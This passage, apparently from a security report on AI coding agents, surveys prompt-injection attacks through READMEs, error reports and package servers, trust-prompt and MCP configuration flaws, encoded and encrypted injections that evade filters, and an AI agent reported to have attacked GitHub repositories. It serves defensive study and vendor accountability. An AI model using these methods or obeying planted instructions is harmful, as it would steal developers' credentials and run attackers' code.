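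Some of the faulty projects named a package that resembled a popular one, others named the right package in a version with known flaws, and others told the installer to use an additional package server. In the last case, Python's installer checks both the public server and the additional one and takes the highest version number, so an attacker's server can replace a well-known package by offering a copy with a higher version number. The table shows, for each of six of the combinations, the number of runs in which it caught the fault.

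| Fault in the instructions | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Copilot, Opus 4.8 | Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Missing hyphen or similar | 30/30 | 19/30 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Untrusted server on the same machine | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
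| Untrusted server on the internet | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Untrusted server named only in the list of packages | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Version with known flaws | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Package recommended by an error message | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Agents were good at spotting wrong package names but poor at spotting wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models were trained on many examples of misspelt package names in security warnings, whereas additional servers are routine in company projects and seldom malicious. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results.

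The two middle rows on untrusted servers show that the outcome depends on the harness as well as the model. Sonnet 4.6 never caught the internet server in Claude Code and always caught it in Copilot, although the project was identical. Opus 4.8 always caught the server on the same machine in Claude Code, but in a larger repeat with Copilot it did so in only 9 of 30 runs. Both differences are far too big to be chance, but they go in opposite directions, so neither harness was safer overall. The model still mattered, since within Claude Code the smaller Haiku 4.5 missed every untrusted server that Opus caught in these rows.

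Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Copilot's system prompt, which contains security guidance. They attribute the second to Claude Code's pause for approval before running a command, which they think gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. The experiment changed the whole harness at once, so it can't confirm either explanation. The Opus result also depends on a debatable case, a package server on the developer's own machine. Such a server is often a legitimate copy of the public one, so the researchers left this fault out of another part of the study. The Sonnet result is clearer because the server was at a throwaway internet address.

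Opus responded impressively in the runs where it caught the local server. It downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that searched for passwords and keys, and refused to continue. The other models usually had the knowledge to object but didn't use it. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time, but the package's code had already run.

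Telling the models to look for a particular fault helped them detect that fault but not others. As the advice about package sources became more specific, the three Codex models' detection of the hidden server rose from 0% to 93%, but their detection of the flawed version stayed at 0%. Sonnet 4.6's detection rose from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 when it was told to check versions against known flaws. An attacker who can read the system prompt would therefore learn which kind of fault the model has been told to look for, and could use a different one.

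Ordinary code can make these checks every time. Bagmar and Saraf wrote about 400 lines of code that inspect an installation command before it runs. The code caught ten of the eleven faults they tried it on, missing only the package recommended by an error message, which every model had refused. They tested it on faults they had designed it to catch, so this result is a best case.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

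Developers can reasonably hope that models will learn to tell data from instructions, and models have improved in some respects. All nine combinations in the set-up study refused the error message's advice in all ten runs. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never ran the attacker's command. Claude Code also stopped when the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete code. AI Now notes that some other agents did not stop.

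These instructions looked out of place. Models are worse at resisting the same request when it looks like part of the work. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against well-defended coding agents, while the same payload hidden in documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time. NVIDIA describes a similar contrast in Cursor, which blocked a direct instruction in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious package from a pull request.

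A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would still have trouble with a poisoned README, because the user asked the agent to set up the project and that involves following the README. The model has to judge whether to trust this particular document, and even a careful human developer can get that wrong. The Sentry attack poses the same problem, since the developer asked the agent to fix the errors and the error report contained a purported fix.

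This is also why a single success rate can't describe how well a model resists injection. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attempt by Xie and colleagues, but it followed the firewall log about nine times out of ten and, in Claude Code, installed from the untrusted internet server every time. The three tests used different tasks and texts, so the numbers don't measure the effect of the carrier alone. They do show that a low success rate for one kind of injection is poor evidence that the rate will be low for another.

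Even a rate of zero needs care. The 90 refusals of the error message are consistent with a small chance of success that happened not to show up. The highest success rate *p* that would still give 90 failures in a row one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3.3%

If each attempt had that chance independently, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success would be

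*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − 0.033) ≈ 21

Real attempts aren't independent, as GPT-5's clustered results showed, so repeating one text against one target may achieve nothing. But an attacker can also try many targets. If a fake error report worked on 1% of agents, and each of the 2,388 organisations Tenet counted had an agent reading its reports, an attacker who sent one to every organisation would succeed at about 24 of them.

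Attackers can also improve the text between attempts. For the DEF CON work, Tenet had one AI agent devise an attack on another, in separate sessions with memory turned off. According to the company, each refusal by the target "revealed the wording it would accept", until the attack worked. AI Now likewise says attackers can use a model's warnings to learn which part of a file to change. Attackers can refine the text this way on their own copy of the agent, so a victim may see only the version that worked.

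## User approval that covers more than the user saw

If the harness will start an attacker's program by itself, the attacker does not need to refine a text until a model complies. Coding agents take settings as well as text from a project's folder, and some of those settings name programs to run. The main protection is that the agent, when it first opens a folder, asks whether the user trusts that folder.

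### What happens when an agent opens a project

Suppose a developer downloads a project and starts a coding agent in its folder. Before the developer types anything, the harness looks for settings files, which teams store with the code so that everyone gets the same tools and rules. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that anyone who can commit to the repository can change these files, and that reviewers tend to treat them as harmless metadata.

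An MCP server is often a program on the developer's own machine, and the project's settings then contain the command that starts it. The harness runs that command when a session begins so that the server's tools are ready. Settings can also define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as at the start of a session or after each edit.

| File in the project | Agent | What it can define |
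|---|---|---|
| `.mcp.json` | Claude Code | Outside tools and the commands that start them |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | Hooks, environment variables, permissions, advance approval of MCP servers |
| `.codex/config.toml` | Codex | Outside tools, the model provider, sandbox and approval rules |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | Outside tools, automatic approval of tools, whether the sandbox is on |
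| `.gemini/.env` | Gemini CLI | Environment variables |

Gemini CLI has the most informative trust prompt of the agents discussed here. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it first scans the folder and lists the project's custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and changes to the user's own settings. It also warns about settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. If the user declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment variables, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call. It saves the answer, so it doesn't ask again for that folder. Users can also trust the parent folder, which covers every project inside it, presumably including any they download later.

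The user's answer protects them only if the settings take effect after they give it, the approval request shows what will run, and the files don't change afterwards. For each of these conditions, researchers have found agents that don't meet it.

### Settings that took effect before the answer

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, first wrote a Claude Code hook that opened the calculator. When they accepted the trust prompt, which mentioned executing files "with your permission", the calculator opened at once, with no further request for permission. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a fuller prompt, which warned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run.

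A careful user would now be harder to fool, so the researchers looked for a way to run commands without the user's consent. They found two settings in Anthropic's documentation that approve MCP servers in advance, one for every server in the project and one for servers listed by name. Either setting could go in a project's own files, where it would approve that project's servers. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened before they had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in September 2025 by making the servers wait for the user's answer.

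The other flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key without running anything on the victim's machine. A project could set the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu first used this setting to route the traffic through their own proxy and study it. They saw that Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the complete API key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. A malicious project could therefore send the key to an attacker's server as soon as the user opened the project.

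The key gave access to files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service did not allow downloads of uploaded files, so the researchers asked Claude to make a copy. The service treated the copy as Claude's output and let them download it. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists a severity of 8.7 for the MCP flaw and only 5.3 for this one, although the stolen key could expose a whole team's files.

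Accounts of the second fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the folder. Utevsky writes in *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from Adversa AI, that Anthropic stopped projects from setting the address at all. If Anthropic only delayed the requests, a project can still redirect the traffic of any user who accepts the folder. Check Point worked with Anthropic on the fixes, so its account is probably more reliable.

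### A question that left out what would run

After the September 2025 fix, Claude Code did not start a project's MCP servers until the user answered its trust prompt, but the project's own settings could still approve those servers. Utevsky found that pressing Enter once at the prompt was therefore enough to start an attacker's program.

The attack needs only two small settings files. The attacker can put the program's code inside the command that starts it, so a scanner looking for suspicious scripts finds none. The program runs outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions, so it can read login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects. Because it starts before the model has requested a tool, it can't be stopped from starting by the model's resistance to prompt injection or by a classifier that reviews the model's actions.

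Claude Code's earlier prompt would have warned the user that `.mcp.json` could run code. It offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. Version 2.1 replaced this with a "quick safety check" that asks whether the user created or trusts the project. The new prompt adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers, and "here" suggests that access is limited to the folder, but an MCP server isn't limited in that way.

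Utevsky then tried the attack on the command-line versions of three other agents. All four agents preselected "yes" and started the project's servers once the user accepted the folder.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Even Gemini CLI's list of server names offers limited protection, because the attacker chooses the names. A server called "linter", after a common tool that checks code for mistakes, would look normal in almost any project. To judge it, the user would need to see the command behind the name and understand what it does.

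### An answer that outlasted the files

Even a user who reads everything before approving a project can end up running a command they never saw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes an attack that starts with a harmless project, which the user approves. An attacker then changes the command for one of the project's MCP servers. The next time the user downloads the latest code and starts the agent, the harness runs the new command without asking, because it saved the user's approval for the folder and not for the files in it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

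Mindgard, a security company, found that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a user's approval can cover more than the user saw. Gemini CLI's detailed prompt doesn't prevent this because it appears only once. The researchers found nine other ways to exploit the gap in Claude Code. Some run commands, and others leak data or plant instructions. Changed settings in Codex can also affect the sandbox and the rules for asking permission.

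The attacker has to get a change into a project the victim already trusts, for example through a colleague's stolen account or a pull request that a maintainer accepts. That is harder than publishing a malicious project and waiting for visitors. But Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a case where a stranger may not need anyone to accept the change. A maintainer approves their own repository for Claude Code and, months later, uses the agent to review pull requests from outsiders. If the maintainer fetches a proposed change into the approved folder, the stranger's settings come with it.

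Cursor had a similar flaw in 2025. It tied the user's approval to an MCP server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and change the command. Cursor acknowledged the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, and released a fix within 13 days. Microsoft's VS Code also asks for approval again when an MCP server's configuration changes. Mindgard reported its findings to the three other vendors in February 2026, and all closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

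### Headless mode, where nobody can answer

A CI runner has no user to ask, so the vendor has to decide what the agent does with an unfamiliar folder. Before version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI automatically trusted folders in this setting. According to Google's advisory in OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI loaded environment variables from the project's `.gemini` folder, which was dangerous in workflows that review pull requests from strangers.

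An outsider could include a `.gemini/.env` file in a pull request. When the workflow opened the proposed code, Gemini CLI read the file. The harness code that starts the sandbox then used the file's contents unsafely in a system command, so the attacker's command ran on the runner itself. Novee Security, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), wrote that this happened "before the agent's sandbox even initialized". The attack didn't require the model to follow any instructions.

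The same advisory covers the `--yolo` allowlist flaw, and reports have confused the two. SC Media's *Google*, for instance, credits Elad Meged and Dan Lisichkin with finding the folder-trust flaw. But Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, credits Meged with that discovery and says he himself found the route from a GitHub issue through the ignored allowlist. He also attributes the severity score of 10 to the allowlist flaw.

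Google's advisory does not divide that score between the two flaws. Google published CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June, two months after the advisory. Its record in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the malicious `.gemini/.env` file, so the number refers to the folder-trust flaw. The record lists Meged and Devansh Batham as the reporters and gives a separate score of 10 under CVSS version 4.0. Some sources show 7.8 instead, which *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists alongside the 10 as the score under CVSS version 3.

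Since the fix, headless runs need explicit trust before they load a project's settings. Google tells maintainers whose workflows handle only trusted contributions to set a variable that grants this trust. It tells those who accept contributions from strangers to secure the workflow first and then set the same variable. This is an improvement because a person now makes the decision. But that single decision covers every pull request the workflow will ever process, and the maintainer makes it without having seen any of them.

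Claude Code also skips its trust check when it runs non-interactively (in headless mode), as Anthropic documents. Utevsky found that Anthropic's GitHub action automatically enabled a project's MCP servers, so an attacker needed to add only `.mcp.json` to a pull request. In a test on Adversa's own repository, the planted server sent out all the runner's environment variables, including a secret placed there for the test.

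### Whether a yes amounts to consent

Vendors defend this design by arguing that when the agent asks whether to trust a folder and the user says yes, the user consents to everything the folder's settings do. In their view, a program that starts afterwards has not bypassed any protection.

Anthropic used this argument when it declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability. According to Utevsky, it replied that the trust prompt is the security boundary for a project's configuration, and that a user who accepts the prompt consents to all of that configuration. CVE-2025-59536 crossed the boundary because the server started before the user answered the prompt. In TrustFall the server starts after the user answers, so the boundary works as designed.

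There are good reasons for this position. Developers who trust a project enough to work on it will usually soon run its tests or build scripts, which can execute any command with the developer's permissions. A malicious project therefore doesn't need an MCP server, and a special warning about one would leave other routes open while adding another prompt for people to click through. The position also makes flaws easy to recognise, because nothing from the project should run before the user answers the prompt, and a researcher can test whether anything does.

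But some people open an unfamiliar project only to look at it, perhaps to have the agent explain the code or check whether it is safe to run. They have a good reason to accept the prompt and don't intend to run the project's tests. With TrustFall, accepting the prompt runs the project's code anyway.

Critics also object that users can't consent to something they don't know about. Anthropic's response to the hooks flaw in 2025 supports this objection. Although the hooks ran after the user had given approval, Anthropic treated that uninformed approval as a problem, publishing a security advisory and adding a fuller warning. Anthropic could answer that the old prompt was incomplete and also contained a false promise to ask for permission. That would explain the advisory, but not why a later version dropped the warning.

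Anthropic is also more careful with another setting, `bypassPermissions`, which lets the model use its built-in tools without asking. If a project turns this on, the user gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Utevsky argues that starting an arbitrary program is more dangerous because it doesn't depend on any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an extra layer on one of them. This may describe the design accurately, but a user who has seen the red warning could reasonably assume that anything at least as dangerous would trigger one too.

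Mindgard's finding raises a different problem, because the user gave approval before the change. According to Mindgard, Anthropic answered that trusting a workspace includes trusting its later contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. Mindgard replies that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file when a pull request changes forty files. OpenAI worried that repeated prompts would teach people to approve without reading. Mindgard replies that these settings rarely change, so new prompts would be rare too, but it gives no figures. Anyone could count the changes in the history of public repositories, and a low number would largely answer OpenAI's worry.

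The argument that the user consented fails in headless mode because the agent asked nobody. A vendor can treat the maintainer who set up the workflow as having consented, but then has to show that the maintainer knew what the workflow would load. Google changed its default for headless mode but closed Mindgard's report as intended behaviour. It evidently considers it a flaw to run without approval, but accepts relying on approval that is out of date.

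Neither Utevsky nor Mindgard tested how users respond to the prompts. To support their claim of consent, vendors would need evidence that people who press Enter understand that programs may start with access to files outside the folder. They could get it by asking users immediately after the prompt. Critics would need to show that a better prompt changes what people do. The existing prompts differ enough to test this by having some users open a malicious project with Claude Code's wording and others with Gemini CLI's list. If both groups accepted the prompt equally often, the shorter wording would still be a poor basis for claiming consent, but replacing it would protect few people.

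A project's settings must do nothing until the user accepts the trust prompt. The prompt doesn't limit what a malicious project can do after that, so the user's approval is weak evidence that the harness can safely start a program.

### What the vendors have changed since

OpenAI's Codex now asks for the user's approval before loading any project settings from a new folder, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026). If the user declines, Codex skips the project's hooks, rules, skills and MCP servers. The prompt appears only once per folder, so it addresses malicious projects that a user opens for the first time but not the later changes that Mindgard described.

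In November 2026, Anthropic documented a separate approval prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`, with exceptions for some sessions. It did not state in that security guidance whether a project's own settings can still approve the servers in advance, the behavior that made TrustFall possible. Claude Code also now starts in a mode where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most of the model's actions, so the trust prompt is one of the few decisions left to the user.

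Anthropic has meanwhile kept correcting individual settings. According to its release notes for 6 November (Anthropic, 2026), a project can no longer turn one of the classifier's checks back on after the user has turned it off, and Claude Code now waits for a folder's own trust prompt before registering that folder's plug-in sources. A separate release fixed a gap that let a project enable outside plug-ins without the user's explicit consent. Utevsky had criticised this setting-by-setting approach in May, after three patches in six months for related flaws. He proposed that Anthropic review all the settings together and ignore any that come from inside the project and widen what can run.

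According to Google's advisory, headless runs now require the folder to be explicitly trusted. According to its documentation, however, folder trust is off by default, and an untrusted folder causes an error in headless mode only when the feature is on. Because it is not entirely clear when the protection applies, maintainers who rely on it should test whether their version refuses an untrusted folder.

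## How the flaws are found, reported and patched

Security researchers look for flaws by comparing an agent's documentation with its behaviour, as a maintainer does on a small scale when testing whether Gemini CLI refuses an untrusted folder. Terra Security, which tests software for weaknesses, found a flaw in Claude Code this way.

### How researchers look for flaws

Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* describes how a researcher there noticed that several AI tools for security testing were little more than wrappers around Claude Code. He wondered what would happen if someone ran one of them on a malicious repository. Claude Code's documentation describes a setting that keeps the agent away from files the user considers sensitive. The researcher protected a file with this setting, then created a symbolic link named `test.py`, which redirects any program that opens it to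 the protected file. Claude Code read the protected file through the link, presumably because it compared the link's name with the user's list of protected files without checking which file the link led to.

An attacker could put such a link in a repository, with a comment saying that the file contains a known bug, and wait for an agent looking for bugs to open it. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2026-25724. Finding it required only the public documentation and a copy of the program, not the source code.

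Researchers also return to products after a fix, as Meged did through three rounds of patches to Claude Code. Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the browser, had a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could give Claude any instructions. Anthropic responded in May 2026 by limiting outside callers to nine ready-made tasks. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026), the security company Manifold then found that a click on a button in the page started a task, and that Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person or a script had clicked.

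A rogue extension could therefore still start the tasks that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, the user had to approve each task first, but tasks ran immediately for anyone who had turned on "Act without asking". Browsers mark clicks made by scripts, and Manifold said one line of code would reject them. In mid-July, eight versions after the fix, Anthropic had not added that line.

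AI models now do much of the searching. Phoenix Security's search of the leaked Claude Code source produced confirmed flaws within hours, and Anthropic has run a far larger search. Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports the company's figures from the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, in which researchers and partners used Anthropic's Mythos model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Finding suspected flaws no longer seems to be the slow part of the work. The project had turned up 23,019 of them, of which 6,202 seemed to be of high or critical severity. More than 1,500 of the serious ones had been confirmed, and almost 100 had patches.

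### An audit of the labelling agent

Meged ended his Black Hat talk with four steps for auditing an agent: list everything it labels safe, find out what acts on each of those labels, look for a decision that a more powerful component relies on, and read the defaults rather than the documentation. The labelling agent is simple enough to illustrate all four. Suppose the project also has a nightly job that hands every issue labelled "bug" to a coding agent with write access.

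The list of things called safe should include the workflow file, which allows seven labels and a few tools, and any project instructions that the harness loads automatically. It should also include the easily overlooked "bug" label, because it marks an issue as ready for the nightly job.

Tracing each entry to whatever acts on it shows that the harness uses the list of tools and the nightly job uses the label. The label transfers trust from the labelling agent to the coding agent, although the labelling agent has established, at most, that issue 412 describes a fault in the app. The coding agent, which can change code, then reads the same stranger's text. Even if the labelling agent ignores every planted instruction and chooses the correct label, it still delivers those instructions to the coding agent.

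The defaults determine who can start the workflow, which tools the harness adds automatically, and whether it enforces the maintainer's allowlist on each call. Reading them may not show whether the list is enforced, since Gemini CLI's harness ignored users' correct allowlists. Wysopal, in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, suggests similar questions for agents, ending with "How do we know that control worked?" The maintainer can test this on a private copy of the repository by getting the agent to request a forbidden command. The prompt for this should go in the developer's instructions rather than in a planted issue, because the model might refuse a prompt from an issue, and the test would then not show whether the harness blocks the command.

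### Comment and Control

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately. The vendor's staff try to reproduce it and decide whether it counts as a flaw, a step called triage. They may then rate its severity, pay the finder a bounty and pass the flaw to developers to fix. If the flaw gets a CVE number, a public notice lists the versions users should replace.

One attack that went through this process at three companies shows how much the outcome depends on the vendor. Aonan Guan used it on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and GitHub's Copilot agent. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he also got Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its API key in a public comment on an issue. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) named the attack after "command and control", the usual term for the server from which an attacker directs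 hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen data.

| Vendor | Triage | Bounty | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted as critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
| GitHub | Closed as a known issue, then reopened | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

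GitHub first said it could not reproduce the problem and that the risk was not significant. Guan replied with code from Copilot's minified package, including the function that removes secrets from the shell's environment and the list of variables it removes. This proved that GitHub had meant to keep those secrets from the agent, and GitHub then reopened the report. Guan might not have been able to contest the decision without taking the harness apart.

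The bounties are a poor guide to the flaws' severity, since the one that its vendor rated critical earned the least. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* partly attributes this to Anthropic's bounty programme, which handles flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety. The same article found that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a security advisory within days of Guan's post, and Claw Times credits The Register with the same finding. Many organisations learn about flaws from software that checks their installed versions against the CVE register. Without an entry, this software can't warn projects still running an old version of the action.

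Terra Security's report on the symbolic link had a more conventional outcome. Anthropic quickly acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.7, and the flaw received a CVE number. The difference probably comes from what each product was supposed to do. Claude Code read a file that a user had told it not to read, so a feature had clearly failed. Anthropic said that the Security Review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so an injection breaks no guarantee. That reasoning fits Copilot less well, because GitHub had written code to withhold the secrets and the code didn't work. But GitHub runs that agent itself, so customers have no version to update, which may have made a CVE seem pointless.

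### Four kinds of fix

Whether or not a flaw gets a number, the vendor has to decide how much to change.

| Kind of fix | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the demonstrated input | Anthropic blocks `ps` in its Security Review action | Another command does the same job |
| Repair the faulty check | Claude Code 2.1.7 handles symbolic links correctly | Other checks have similar gaps |
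| Remove the capability | Claude Code stops approving four network commands automatically | Attackers find another capability that serves the purpose |
| Redesign the trust model | Gemini CLI requires explicit trust and enforces allowlists in headless runs | Existing workflows stop working, or maintainers grant trust too freely |

Guan's attack on the Anthropic action used `ps`, a command that lists running programs and can also show their environment variables. Anthropic blocked `ps`, but Linux keeps the same information in files, as Meged's attacks showed, and Guan points out that any command that prints a file can read it. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he did not attempt a complete attack on the patched version, so nobody has shown that such a variant works from start to finish. Guan would have preferred Anthropic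 to permit only the few tools a code reviewer needs.

Repairing a check works well if the developers can state exactly what it should verify. They can do this for symbolic links, where the harness should find the file a name leads to and compare that file with the user's list. The same check then applies to every link, whatever its name.

Removing a capability makes sense when there is no such rule. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code data exfiltration with DNS requests* describes an earlier flaw in which Claude Code ran `ping`, `nslookup`, `dig` and `host` without asking. All four look up the internet address for a name, which sends the name to a server run by its owner. An attacker who owns the name can therefore receive a secret placed inside it. Anthropic took the four commands off the list of those that run without asking, rather than trying to recognise suspicious names. That closed this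 route completely, although Meged later found that fetching approved web pages could also send out secrets.

### Why blocking one input invites another

Salt Labs, a group of security researchers, tested how the AI agent Manus handles email from strangers. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes the work, published in autumn 2026. The researchers connected Manus to a Gmail account and sent it an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the owner. But to the researchers, Manus appeared to have started following the instruction before a security mechanism stopped it, so the protection depended on recognising the danger in time.

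Salt Labs looked for a form that the mechanism would not recognise. After trying more common encodings, its researchers used JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript programs with only a few punctuation marks. Manus decoded the text by running it, so the stranger's code, which was harmless in this test, ran inside the agent's environment. Manus warned the owner only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bounty programme and says that the attack no longer works.

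A rule against JSFuck would leave every other encoding available. Filters inspect text as it arrives, but an agent can transform the text before acting on it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an extreme case, an attack by Rony Utevsky of Adversa, who also wrote TrustFall. He encrypted the instructions and put them on a web page along with the key. When a user asked xAI's Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Adversa reported the attack to xAI in June, and it still worked in August.

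To catch such text in advance, a filter would have to apply every transformation the agent might apply. It can't, because an agent that can write and run programs has no fixed list of transformations. Filters still stop crude attacks and make the others harder.

### What a patch does not reach

Prompt injection can't be patched in the usual sense, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Google responded to Comment and Control by adding warnings to the system prompt, which may make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. But Guan notes that the agent still has the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the warnings can still do just as much with them.

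This leaves vendors with flaws they acknowledge but can't fix. According to Willison (2025), Google's bounty page for its coding tool Antigravity listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that the company was working on. Reports of known issues earn no reward. This policy keeps Google from paying repeatedly for the same weakness, but it also discourages researchers from showing what new harms the weakness makes possible.

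Some fixes don't reach the people who need them. A project that uses an agent on GitHub normally has its own workflow file, often copied from the vendor's example. When the vendor improves the example, the copies don't change. The agent's software can update automatically if the workflow is set to use the latest version, but the copied file still determines who can start the agent and what its token can do.

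A real attack in February 2026 exploited a workflow of this kind at Ambient Code, an open-source project that used Claude to review proposed changes. The workflow contained a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, writes that Anthropic's official examples never use this setting, but The Next Web found it in Anthropic's example for sorting issues. Anthropic's software printed a security warning about the setting in the job's log but still ran. A vendor could instead make new versions refuse such a configuration, as Google did with untrusted folders, but this would break workflows whose owners had chosen it deliberately.

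### When the fix gives the flaw away

Vendors and researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The finder often gives the vendor 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing it. The arrangement protects users as long as nobody else finds the flaw first and attackers take longer to understand the fix than users take to install it.

AI tools have weakened both assumptions. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a researcher named Anand reported that customers of an online shop could complete purchases without paying. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report this in six weeks. With so many reports, others may have found the flaw and said nothing. In another of his examples, it took half an hour to turn a published patch into a working attack.

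Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described an even shorter interval in August. Developers normally discuss a fix in public for several days before releasing it. He said that "within about ten minutes" his website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw under discussion (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Madhavapeddy also gave his own agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found a way to exploit it. He said he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available" (Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

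The flaw was very probably in Cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The Cohttp flaw matches the requests he describes, and the notice *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* names him among the people who wrote the fix. Cohttp removed steps leading out of the public folder from a web address before decoding the address, so encoded steps got through. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's centre for computer security incidents, dates the private report to 11 August and the public fix to 14 August. vuln.today's *Cohttp* lists the flaw's CVE number on 29 August. Anyone who relied on the CVE register therefore heard about the flaw 15 days after the fix revealed it.

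The ten-minute figure comes from one website. Automated scanners have tried this type of request on websites for many years, so some would have arrived anyway. A count of similar requests in the days before the fix would show whether there was an increase. The experiment with his own agents is better evidence, because it shows that a vague description can be enough even if nobody was watching the repository that day.

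Attackers have become faster, and the people who write fixes are overloaded. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He says about three quarters contain something that needs attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number within two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes fixes with the number still pending. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, as saying that the project receives four to five times as many reports as in 2024 and that their quality is much higher.

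Some developers have concluded that the benefits of secrecy no longer outweigh its drawbacks. A message archived by Openwall (2026) considers making some reports public as soon as they arrive. It argues that overworked teams already break embargoes by accident, that developers paste secret reports into public AI services to save time, and that openness would let more people help with the repair. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists Madhavapeddy's proposals, which partly conflict with this approach: writing fixes in private, releasing them continuously, and having the companies that carry web traffic block attacks on sites that haven't updated.

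Agent vendors face the same choice. Codex and Gemini CLI have public code, so a fix can be visible before users receive it. Anthropic can prepare a fix for Claude Code in private, but once it is released, anyone can compare the new package with the old one. In both cases the safest fix reaches users within hours, which a copied workflow file prevents.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the flaws described so far are known from researchers' demonstrations. The clearest reported case of a criminal exploiting an agent was at Cline, where a hijacked issue-sorting agent led to an unauthorised release. The best-documented campaign came days later and involved AI on both sides.

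Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. On 1 March, Robinson (2026) warned open-source projects about it in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Sharma, of the security company StepSecurity, reconstructed the attacks from the public logs.

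| Project | How the attack was meant to work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered a script that checks proposed changes | Code ran and stole a token with write access |
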